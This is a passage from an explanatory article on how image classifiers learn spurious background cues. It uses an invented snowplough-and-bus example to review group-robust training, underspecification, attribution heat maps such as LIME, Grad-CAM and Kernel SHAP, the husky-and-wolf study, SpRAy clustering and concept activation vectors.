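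An imperfect record can still be useful. In another experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for gender with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as whether the person wore glasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training. If the county's cameras had stored the date, the month might have been a similar stand-in for snow, though someone would first have had to suspect that the season mattered.

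### A higher score for the worse classifier

*Why Should I Trust You?* gives a measured example of the same problem in text, where the wrong classifier gets the better test score. The researchers trained a support vector machine to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. The word "Posting", which came from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers would not have been enough, because the classifier also used the names of people who posted often.

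The researchers trained a second version after removing many of these words by hand. They tested both versions on held-out messages and on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, with 819 pages in each class.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original text | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned text | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original version scored 5.4 points higher than the cleaned version on the held-out messages but 11.7 points lower on the web pages, where guessing would give 50%. Some of its drop comes from the change in the kind of text, from newsgroup messages to web pages, since the cleaned version also lost almost 20 points. But both versions faced the same change, so the reversal in their ranking is good evidence that the removed headers and names had raised the original version's score without helping it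 identify the subject itself.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers that use different rules can also have the same test accuracy. If the county's shape rule were right 95% of the time, it would be as accurate as the snow rule, and the random numbers at the start of training might determine which rule a network learned.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied ties of this kind in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers with about the same accuracy on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases like the county's original one, where the shortcut scores better and every well-trained classifier should have the same fault. An underspecified procedure may be able to produce a good classifier, but the test score can't show whether it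 has.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection, was more accurate and more consistent on pixelated pictures, but its copies' scores still varied about nine times as much on those as on ordinary pictures.

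Pixelation is not a background, so this experiment doesn't show that some copies relied on scenery more than others. A second experiment is closer to the county's problem with lenses. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them were nearly identical in how closely their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies on each of the four familiar camera types, but they clearly differed on the new one.

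A simulation in *Why Should I Trust You?* shows that classifiers with nearly equal validation accuracy can differ in accuracy on test data. The researchers added ten meaningless features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of classifiers until they found some whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Because they searched for such pairs, the result shows that they exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

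### Right answers from meaningless pixels

A correct answer on a test picture is weak evidence that the classifier recognised the object. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence in its own prediction, until only 5% of each picture's pixels remained. One network classified 92.5% of the full pictures correctly, and the same percentage of the reduced ones. Four people shown reduced pictures of this kind got 19.2% right on average, where guessing would give 10%.

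Overinterpretation is the study's term for a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. To check that this evidence wasn't just a quirk of one network's confidence, the researchers trained new networks only on these pixels from the training pictures. The new networks correctly classified 92.5% of test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 50.3% when a random 5% of pixels was kept instead. On ImageNet, networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy. The selected pixels often lay outside the object. For example, a network could identify a pizza from the edge of the plate and the table.

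The retraining result doesn't show how much of the new networks' accuracy came from patterns in the photographs and how much from the choice of pixels. The original network chose the pixels separately for each picture, so their arrangement may carry information about its prediction, and a new network could learn to use that information. In one comparison, a network classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, but another network of the same design, trained on full pictures, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. This fits the researchers' view that the photographs contain many different patterns a network could use, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the arrangement of the pixels.

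Under either reading, a good test score doesn't show that the network used the parts of the picture a person would use, because the original network needed only 5% of the pixels to repeat almost all its correct answers.

### When snow and vehicle never come apart

The two rules give different answers on the county's 50 exceptions. Suppose instead that all 500 ploughs were in snow, all 500 buses were on bare ground, and the shape rule were perfect. Both rules would then classify every picture correctly. Accuracy, worst-class accuracy and any other score that depends only on the answers and the labels would be the same for both, however the county divided the pictures. Neither high confidence nor more photographs with the same pattern would show whether a classifier was using the snow or the blade.

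*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this extreme case a perfect spurious correlation. Even if someone records the snow, worst-group accuracy can't help, because two of the four groups are empty and their accuracy can't be measured. D'Amour and colleagues describe the more general problem as a lack of positivity, the statistical term for data in which some combinations of variables never occur.

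A single missing group is enough to hide a fault. Suppose the collection included ploughs without snow but no buses in snow. A classifier that relied only on snow would make visible mistakes on those ploughs. But one that answered "snowplough" whenever it found either snow or a blade would get every picture in the collection right, and would still mislabel every bus in a snowstorm. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies data with one such gap, and notes that existing methods for unbalanced classes cannot deal with it directly. Standard datasets also have gaps. NICO++, one of the 12 that Yang and colleagues used, has no training pictures for some combinations of class and setting.

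Even if exceptions exist, a test set of ordinary size will probably miss them when they are very rare. If one picture in 1,000 broke the association between snow and vehicle type, a random test set of 200 would have about an 82% chance of containing no exceptions. The snow rule would then score 100%. A single photograph of a bus in snow would be enough to distinguish it from the shape rule.

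## Can a heat map of important pixels reveal it?

An attribution map is a heat map that scores each pixel or region of one picture by its contribution to one prediction. Unlike a test score, which only counts right answers, the map gives some idea of which parts of the picture led to the answer. If a classifier labels a bus "snowplough" and the map gives high scores to the snowy ground around the bus, the snow may well have caused the error. Making the map doesn't require a record of which pictures contain snow.

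"Contribution" has no single definition, though, and the four methods described here measure it differently.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced. It treats the classifier as a sealed box and only needs to run it on altered pictures. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe five steps:

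1. Divide the picture into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Make many copies of the picture, typically 1,000, and hide a random selection of segments in each.
3. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for copies that keep more of the original.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and note the probability of the class in question.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which segments are visible. Each segment's coefficient is its score on the map.

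In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The classifier gives copy z the probability f(z), and z′ marks each of the copy's segments as 1 if visible or 0 if hidden. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* uses it to limit how many segments receive a score, with a limit of ten in its photograph example.

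In the invented county, the classifier that weighed snow and shape correctly gave a bus in snow a 68% probability of being a snowplough. Suppose the picture of this bus has only two segments, the ground and the vehicle. Suppose also that LIME hides the ground with a green patch, which the classifier treats as ground without snow, and that hiding the vehicle removes all evidence about its shape.

| Ground | Vehicle | Probability of "snowplough" |
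|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 68% |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.6% |
| Visible | Hidden | 95% |
| Hidden | Hidden | 5% |

If the four copies have equal weight, the best linear model gives the ground a score of +0.79 and the vehicle −0.16. The map would show the snow as evidence for "snowplough" and the bus as weak evidence against it, which fairly describes how this classifier got its answer.

LIME fits a linear model, so it assumes that the effects of the segments roughly add up. It also assumes that hiding a segment removes its information.

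### Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP

The gradient of a prediction with respect to a pixel measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the prediction. A map of plain gradients can mislead when the classifier is confident, because tiny changes then have almost no effect. Snow pixels could have gradients near zero even if the snow determined the prediction. For a standard two-class output, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%.

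Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of pictures that fade in from a baseline, often a black image. If x is the picture and b the baseline, the score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average, for k = 1 to n, of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the picture b + (k/n)(x − b).

With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the picture and the baseline. The method assumes that the baseline contains no information. This assumption is risky for snow, because a pixel with the same colour as the baseline always scores zero. With a white baseline, pure white snow would score zero even if it alone had decided the prediction.

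Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, tested a version of Integrated Gradients, without the factor in front, on networks that label every pixel of a picture. They put handwritten digits on textured backgrounds and tied one texture to one digit, with the texture in either the top or the bottom half. The maps put weight on the background for the digit with the planted link, but they also put a lot there for digits without one, and they located the half containing the texture no better than chance. Hoyer and colleagues' own method, which looks for the smallest part of the background that must stay visible to preserve the prediction, put more than 90% of the background weight in the correct half. Hoyer and colleagues were testing their own method on an artificial task, but the failure of the gradient maps is still worrying because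 the planted cue was large and regular.

Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, a common type of image network that builds up a picture's features in layers. One of the last layers contains a stack of coarse grids. Each grid responds to some pattern, and its cells correspond roughly to positions in the picture. If Aₖ is grid k and y is the network's raw score for the class, Grad-CAM computes

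αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all cells of the grid,

map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ).

A grid therefore counts for more when raising its values would raise the class score. The method relies on each cell reflecting the part of the picture at its position, but a cell in a late layer draws on a much wider area. A hot spot on the bus may therefore be partly due to the snow beside it. Setting negative values to zero also discards evidence against the class. In the county example, Grad-CAM could show that snow favoured "snowplough", but not that the shape of the bus counted against that label.

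Kernel SHAP defines a region's contribution as its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the regions of the picture and the payoff is the prediction. A region's score is the average change in the prediction when that region becomes visible, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. In the two-segment example, revealing the ground first raises the probability from 5% to 95%, and revealing it after the vehicle raises it from 0.6% to 68%, so the ground's score is +0.79. The vehicle's score is −0.16. The two scores add up to 0.63, the difference between the prediction with both segments visible (68%) and with neither visible (5%).

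These are the same scores that LIME gave, but only because there are so few segments. With 49 regions, there are about 563 trillion combinations of visible and hidden ones, so Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of them and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does. When s of M regions are visible, the weight is

(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. Combinations with nearly everything or nearly nothing visible get the most weight. With these weights, and with the model forced to match the predictions for the full picture and the fully hidden one, the coefficients over all the combinations are exactly the Shapley values.

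The choice of weights can decide whether a map shows the snow. Suppose snow fills ten segments and a classifier gives "snowplough" a probability of 1 whenever at least one of them is visible, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each segment is 0.1. A linear fit that weights all combinations equally gives each segment only 0.002, because hiding one changes the output only if the other nine are already hidden, which is true in one of 512 combinations. LIME gives more weight to lightly altered copies, which would lower the score further. A map can therefore almost miss the snow because it fills so many segments.

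### Huskies and wolves

The best-known evidence that maps expose a background shortcut is an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Inception, an image network from Google. Early layers mostly detect colours and textures, which probably made the snow even easier to learn. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

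Their subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same pictures with LIME maps and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

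| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but the experiment had no control group. The same students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and being asked again is a hint that the first answer missed something. Some of them might have noticed the snow on a second look without a heat map. Twelve had already named it after the first look, though all of them also suggested other patterns.

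The ten pictures were also close to ideal for discovering that snow matters, because they included one mistake of each kind. Ten random pictures from the county's collection would include both a bus in snow and a plough without snow only about 5% of the time. Someone looking at typical pictures would mostly see correctly labelled ploughs with both the blade and the snow highlighted, and could reasonably think that nothing was wrong.

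*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) observes that most analyses of heat maps are still qualitative, go through one image at a time and assume that people can see the cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position between images, which makes them harder to find one image at a time. Researchers can also cluster the maps of a whole dataset before anyone inspects them, an approach that *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) traces back to 2019.

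Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky and wolf test with the missing control groups. They divided 242 people recruited online into eight groups. Six groups each saw maps from a different method, one saw no maps, and one saw maps that a program had made without using the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help participants predict its answers.

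| Maps shown during study | Correct predictions of the classifier's answers, third round |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Made without the classifier | 61.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 78.0% |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Over the three rounds, people predicted the classifier significantly better with Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no maps, but not with Integrated Gradients maps. The test did not include LIME. It is better evidence than the original experiment because maps unrelated to the classifier didn't help, so the benefit can't have come from paying closer attention to a picture with colours on it. However, the test didn't measure whether people would stop trusting the classifier.

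The benefit disappeared on a harder task, in which Colin and colleagues used two similar ImageNet classes, kit fox and red fox, that a standard network often confused. None of the six methods helped people predict the network's answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, which isn't enough when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so the husky test suits attribution maps unusually well. The husky test was also not a blinded user study, in which participants have no hint of which cue to look for.

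### Hiding snow behind snow

LIME's assumption that hiding a segment removes its information is often false for snow. By default, LIME fills a hidden segment with the segment's own average colour, which *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) calls mean replacement. For snow, that colour is roughly white, so the hidden segment can still look like snow.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, raised this objection against the husky result. They took a photograph of a husky in snow that Inception v3, a later version of the network, labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. They then hid every segment except the one that LIME had scored highest. When they filled each hidden segment with its average colour, the snowy segments became an off-white mosaic that still looked like snow, and the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, the probability fell to 9%, and the network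 ranked "Siberian husky" higher. Sokol and Flach concluded that changes as small as averaging the colours of snow might have little influence on the prediction, which casts doubt on LIME's estimate of the snow's importance.

In the county example, suppose that LIME covers the ground with white instead of green, and that the classifier responds to the white as it does to snow. The probability of "snowplough" is then 68% when the bus is visible and 95% when it is hidden, whether or not the ground is covered. The ground's score falls from +0.79 to zero, and the bus's score becomes −0.27. The classifier hasn't changed, but the map now shows only a bus that counts against the label, so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose "snowplough".

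The objection is weaker than it may seem as an argument against the husky experiment itself. If hidden snow still looked like snow, LIME should have understated its importance, yet the map highlighted it. The 60 further pictures also showed independently that the classifier's predictions depended on snow. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the hidden segments as greyed out, so the researchers may not have used average colours. Sokol and Flach also tested a different classifier. The objection matters more for people who don't already know whether their classifier relies on snow, because a map that didn't highlight snow would reassure them.

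Using one colour for all segments also assumes that the classifier does not associate that colour with any class, as Sokol and Flach point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020). White patches could count as evidence for a snowplough, and dark grey ones could pass for a clear road. Black is not neutral either, so part of the fall from 77% to 9% may come from the black patches themselves rather than the loss of what they cover. Text doesn't have this problem because a program can delete a word, while there is no equivalent way to delete part of a photograph. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, LIME found on average more than 90% of the words that matter to text classifiers limited to ten words per document.

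Lindl and colleagues tried eight replacement colours, including black and the average of the neighbouring segments, on a photograph of a sticking plaster. LIME did not score the plaster as the most important segment with any of these colours, but it did when they used inpainting, in which a generative model fills each gap with realistic content. The inpainted pictures were also much closer to real photographs by a standard measure, at a distance of 6.7 compared with 30.5 for average colours.

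Inpainting may work better for a plaster than for snow, because the inpainting model fills a gap with whatever would plausibly be there. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, it reconstructed three hidden rose hips from traces left at the edge of the gap, until they widened the gap. A gap in a snowy road would presumably be filled with more snowy road, and the snow's score would again be close to zero. Replacing the snow with a different background would avoid this, but someone would have to suspect the background first.

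The other assumption, that effects add up, also fails in practice. In the *LIMEtree* example, the two highest-scoring segments had scores of 0.41 and 0.33. When only the first was visible, the probability was 77%, and uncovering the second raised it by 4 percentage points. The segments contained much of the same evidence, and a linear model can't represent that overlap.

### Traffic signs in town and country

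People often judge a classifier by how much of its heat map's highlighting falls on the object, and take highlighting on the background as a sign of a shortcut. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated images of German traffic signs so that they could control the backgrounds exactly.

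They made six datasets, each with 82 kinds of sign, 41,000 training pictures and 49,200 test pictures. In three datasets, each sign appeared where German traffic rules make it most likely, so a warning about wild animals stood in the countryside and a warning about children stood in a town. In the other three, they chose the background at random. Within each set of three, the camera angle was fixed in one dataset, varied moderately in another and varied a lot in the third, but this had no clear effect on the maps.

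For each picture, they calculated the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. The table gives the averages for networks trained on straight-on views, all tested on the same 16,400 pictures with correlated backgrounds.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random backgrounds in training | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, random | Grad-CAM, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
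| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

With Kernel SHAP, the share on the sign was a little lower after training with correlated backgrounds, as expected if the networks had learned to use them. For ConvNeXt-Small, Grad-CAM gave the opposite result, so anyone using it alone would have judged the wrong network to be more dependent on the background. Over all three camera settings and both methods, 15 of 18 comparisons went in the expected direction, so the maps did reflect some difference. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.007, but they only reflect the choice of test pictures. The maps for each setting came from a single trained network, and retraining might move the averages by more than that.

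The background share itself is even harder to interpret than differences in it. Random backgrounds carried no information about the sign, yet Kernel SHAP still placed about a third of ConvNeXt-Small's positive attribution outside the sign. Correlated backgrounds raised that share by less than three percentage points. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP also gave background shares 18 percentage points apart for the same ResNet-50, so there is no obvious threshold above which a share should cause alarm.

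The correlation also had very little effect on accuracy. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on correlated backgrounds, classified 99.89% of test pictures correctly when the backgrounds kept the correlation and 99.80% when they were random. For the straight-on view, every network trained on correlated backgrounds lost about a tenth of a percentage point when the backgrounds were random. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, and knowing whether the background is town or country does little to narrow down which of 82 signs is present.

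The shape of the sign affected the maps more than the correlation did. With ConvNeXt-Small and random backgrounds, the share on the sign was 0.738 for rectangular signs, 0.669 for round ones and 0.624 for triangular ones. Geometry may explain some of this, because the maps scored squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and a triangle fills only half of the box around it, so more of each square lies outside the sign. But when Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the share was higher than in networks trained on all the signs, by 0.074 for triangles, 0.042 for circles and 0.030 for rectangles. All three increases are larger than the 0.026 difference between random and correlated backgrounds.

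Their explanation is that a network has to compare a sign with its surroundings to detect its outline, and the outline is useless if all the signs have the same one. This is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had an easier task, with 25 classes instead of 82. The explanation would also apply to vehicles. A classifier that recognises a bus by its silhouette uses the edge between the bus and the snow, so a heat map could highlight the snow even though any other background would have worked as well.

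### A bright background and a harmful shortcut

A classifier can attend to the background without relying on a harmful shortcut. It may use the surroundings to find an object's outline, rely on them too slightly to change its answer, or use context that remains reliable wherever people use the classifier. A bright background on a heat map is therefore a reason to check whether the background is causing mistakes. In an example from Hoyer and colleagues, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and their map highlighted the surroundings. When they removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly, which showed that the background had caused the mistake.

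A classifier can also rely on a shortcut without attending to the background. Suppose that most of the county's ploughs had snow on the bonnet while most of its buses were clean. The classifier could then use white bonnets as its cue, and a perfectly accurate map would place all the attribution on the vehicle. People would usually take that as a sign of a healthy classifier, but this one would call a bus with snow on its bonnet a snowplough. Orange warning lights would cause the same problem. Measuring how much attribution falls inside the vehicle's outline can't catch these shortcuts, because the outline separates the vehicle from the scenery, not the features that define the class from those that merely accompany it.

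Other cues have no location. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and notes that the presence or absence of segments cannot explain it. Every segment is sepia, so if LIME hides one behind its average colour, the patch is still sepia. If it hides one behind grey, the rest of the photograph still has the tone. The scores are small and spread over the whole picture, or they reflect how the classifier responds to grey patches. Kernel SHAP would divide the credit among all the regions, which is arithmetically correct but does not show that the cue was the tone.

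The county's photographs could contain several cues of this kind, such as the flat light of an overcast winter day or a bluish tint from one camera. The slight blur in the bus company's pictures would be even harder to detect with a heat map, because blur shows mainly at edges, and many of the edges in a photograph of a bus belong to the bus. If a classifier relied on the blur, its map would probably highlight the windows, wheels and lettering, which are the parts a person would hope it was using.

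## How can one find a confounder that nobody has thought of?

Checking heat maps one by one is tedious for the county's 1,000 photographs and impractical for the million or so in ImageNet. Other methods search a whole dataset at once and produce a short list of candidate cues, each illustrated by a few pictures. A person must still look at those pictures and decide whether a cue such as snow is part of what defines a snowplough, but doesn't have to think of the cue beforehand.

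### Sorting heat maps into clusters

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups pictures by the appearance of their heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues published it in 2019, and their best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Only some of the horse pictures had a tag, so anyone who checked a handful of heat maps could have seen nothing but highlighted horses. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure in their reproducibility study, and it comes down to six steps:

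1. Make a heat map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps, which saves time and makes the result less sensitive to small differences.
3. Measure how similar the maps are, and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
4. Use the links to give every picture a few coordinates, so that pictures with similar maps lie close together.
5. Divide the pictures into clusters, with an algorithm or by eye on a plot.
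6. Look at pictures from each cluster and work out what the classifier was using.

The heat maps in step 1 usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network until every pixel has a share. If unit i contributes zᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and got two-thirds of its input from one unit and a third from another, it passes 0.6 back to the first and 0.3 to the second. No relevance is lost along the way, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

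In step 3, the similarity of two maps hᵢ and hⱼ is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two maps at distance σ have a similarity of 0.61, and two maps three times as far apart have a similarity of 0.01. Pairs that aren't near neighbours have their similarity set to zero. The maps of tagged horse pictures all have a hot spot in a corner, so they resemble each other more than they resemble maps that highlight the animal.

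Step 4, which gives the method its name, uses the table of similarities S and a diagonal matrix D that holds each picture's total similarity to the others. SpRAy computes the eigenvectors of L = I − D⁻¹S that have the smallest eigenvalues, and a picture's entries in these eigenvectors are its coordinates. If the tagged pictures form one connected network and the untagged pictures another, with no links between them, two eigenvalues are exactly zero. In the two corresponding coordinates, all the tagged pictures fall on one point and all the untagged pictures on another. In real data, stray links between the two groups spread these points into clouds.

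The maps can also come from a layer deep inside the network. People can't read such maps, but SpRAy can use them to separate cues in the same part of a picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast. Even a cue with no location, such as a bluish tint from one of the county's cameras, could therefore produce a cluster.

### A test with known confounders

To evaluate a search for unknown confounders, one must know what it should have found. Delzer and Bender therefore took five datasets with a recorded confounder, withheld the record, and checked how much of it they could recover with SpRAy.

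| Dataset | Task | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle dormant or growing? | Size of the follicle |

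They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 1,000 pictures per version. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the confounder and 98% of the other class had the opposite value, giving groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 pictures. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and only the other was skewed, giving groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. They kept the natural imbalance of Follicles, a real medical dataset of 1,507 images.

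The classifiers trained on these pictures learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Camelyon17, for example, accuracy was 99.0% on validation pictures with the same skew as the training pictures, 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% on the worst group. The classifier for blond hair depended less on its confounder, probably because gender is harder to detect in a picture than a colour cast. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.2% in the symmetric version.

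SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine versions. The table covers the four of these with rare groups of exactly 10 pictures. The symmetric versions have two such groups.

| Dataset version | Pictures assigned to each rare group | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 9 |

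The result on Squares is almost perfect, but the background there is a plain shade of grey. On Camelyon17, SpRAy's labels were right for 71.3% and 64.5% of the healthy-tissue pictures from the two hospitals, but guessing would have been right about half the time because each hospital supplied half of those pictures. On Follicles, accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 96.5% depending on the group. Delzer and Bender got no usable groups for asymmetric Smiling or either version of Blond, and on symmetric Camelyon17 they could separate only the cancerous tissue.

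The failure on the watermark surprised them, since the main original example was a tag in the corner of the image. But the horse classifier's tag was either present or absent, while every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Ten pictures may also be too few to form a recognisable cluster when the faces differ so much.

Even the good results depended on knowing what to look for. Standard clustering algorithms almost never recovered the groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, and they had to try many settings. The clearest plots came from a middle layer of the network for Squares, but from one of the last layers for most of the other datasets. Heat maps that looked sensible to a person did not reliably give better clusters. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounder would have found the same groups. This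 doubt matters more for the county than any of the percentages, because the county has no record of snow to compare its plots with.

Two of the failures are encouraging for anyone looking for unknown confounders. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some images from one hospital and happened to appear only in those of healthy tissue. On Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender had planned neither cue and counted both as distractions, but an auditor hopes to find unplanned cues that go with one class. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the classifiers depended on either cue.

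### Repairing a classifier with the wrong groups

Most methods for removing a confounder's influence require a record of which pictures belong to which group. Delzer and Bender ran four such methods, once with the true groups and once with the groups SpRAy found. One was Group DRO, the method from the Waterbirds experiments. Another, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group. The other two estimate a direction inside the network that leads from pictures without the confounder to pictures with it. P-ClArC removes the differences between pictures along that direction, and RR-ClArC trains the classifier further with a penalty for sensitivity to it.

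The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies, in per cent. The first number in each pair comes from the true groups and the second from SpRAy's.

| Dataset version | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
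| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

SpRAy's groups gave a lower figure than the true groups in 14 of the 20 comparisons, though the repair usually still helped a little. Averages hide the worst results. On asymmetric Camelyon17, accuracy on the worst group was 42.1% before any repair. Group DRO raised it to 75.6% with the true groups but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's, and both ClArC methods followed the same pattern. A repair that relies on badly drawn groups can therefore leave the people it should protect worse off than no repair would.

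Some of the differences are noise. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did seven points better with SpRAy's groups than with the true groups, even though the two groupings were almost identical. The rare groups had so few validation pictures that choosing the best version of a model was partly luck, and each dataset had only one starting classifier.

A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, needs no group labels. It alters pictures so that the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the answer should have changed. It averaged 94.5% on symmetric Squares and 83.9% on Follicles, and had the highest average in six of the nine versions, even compared with methods that used the true groups. But the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The method did not change the average on asymmetric Camelyon17.

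### Directions that stand for a concept

The direction that P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use is a concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 along with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to a class such as zebra.

To make a vector for snow, the county would collect pictures with and without snow, run them through the network and record the activations at one layer, which are the outputs of that layer's units. It would then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards snow. If a is the list of activations for a new picture, and h is the rest of the network from that layer to the score for "snowplough", the sensitivity to snow is

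S = ∇h(a) · v.

A positive S means that a small step towards snow would raise the score. TCAV measures the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive.

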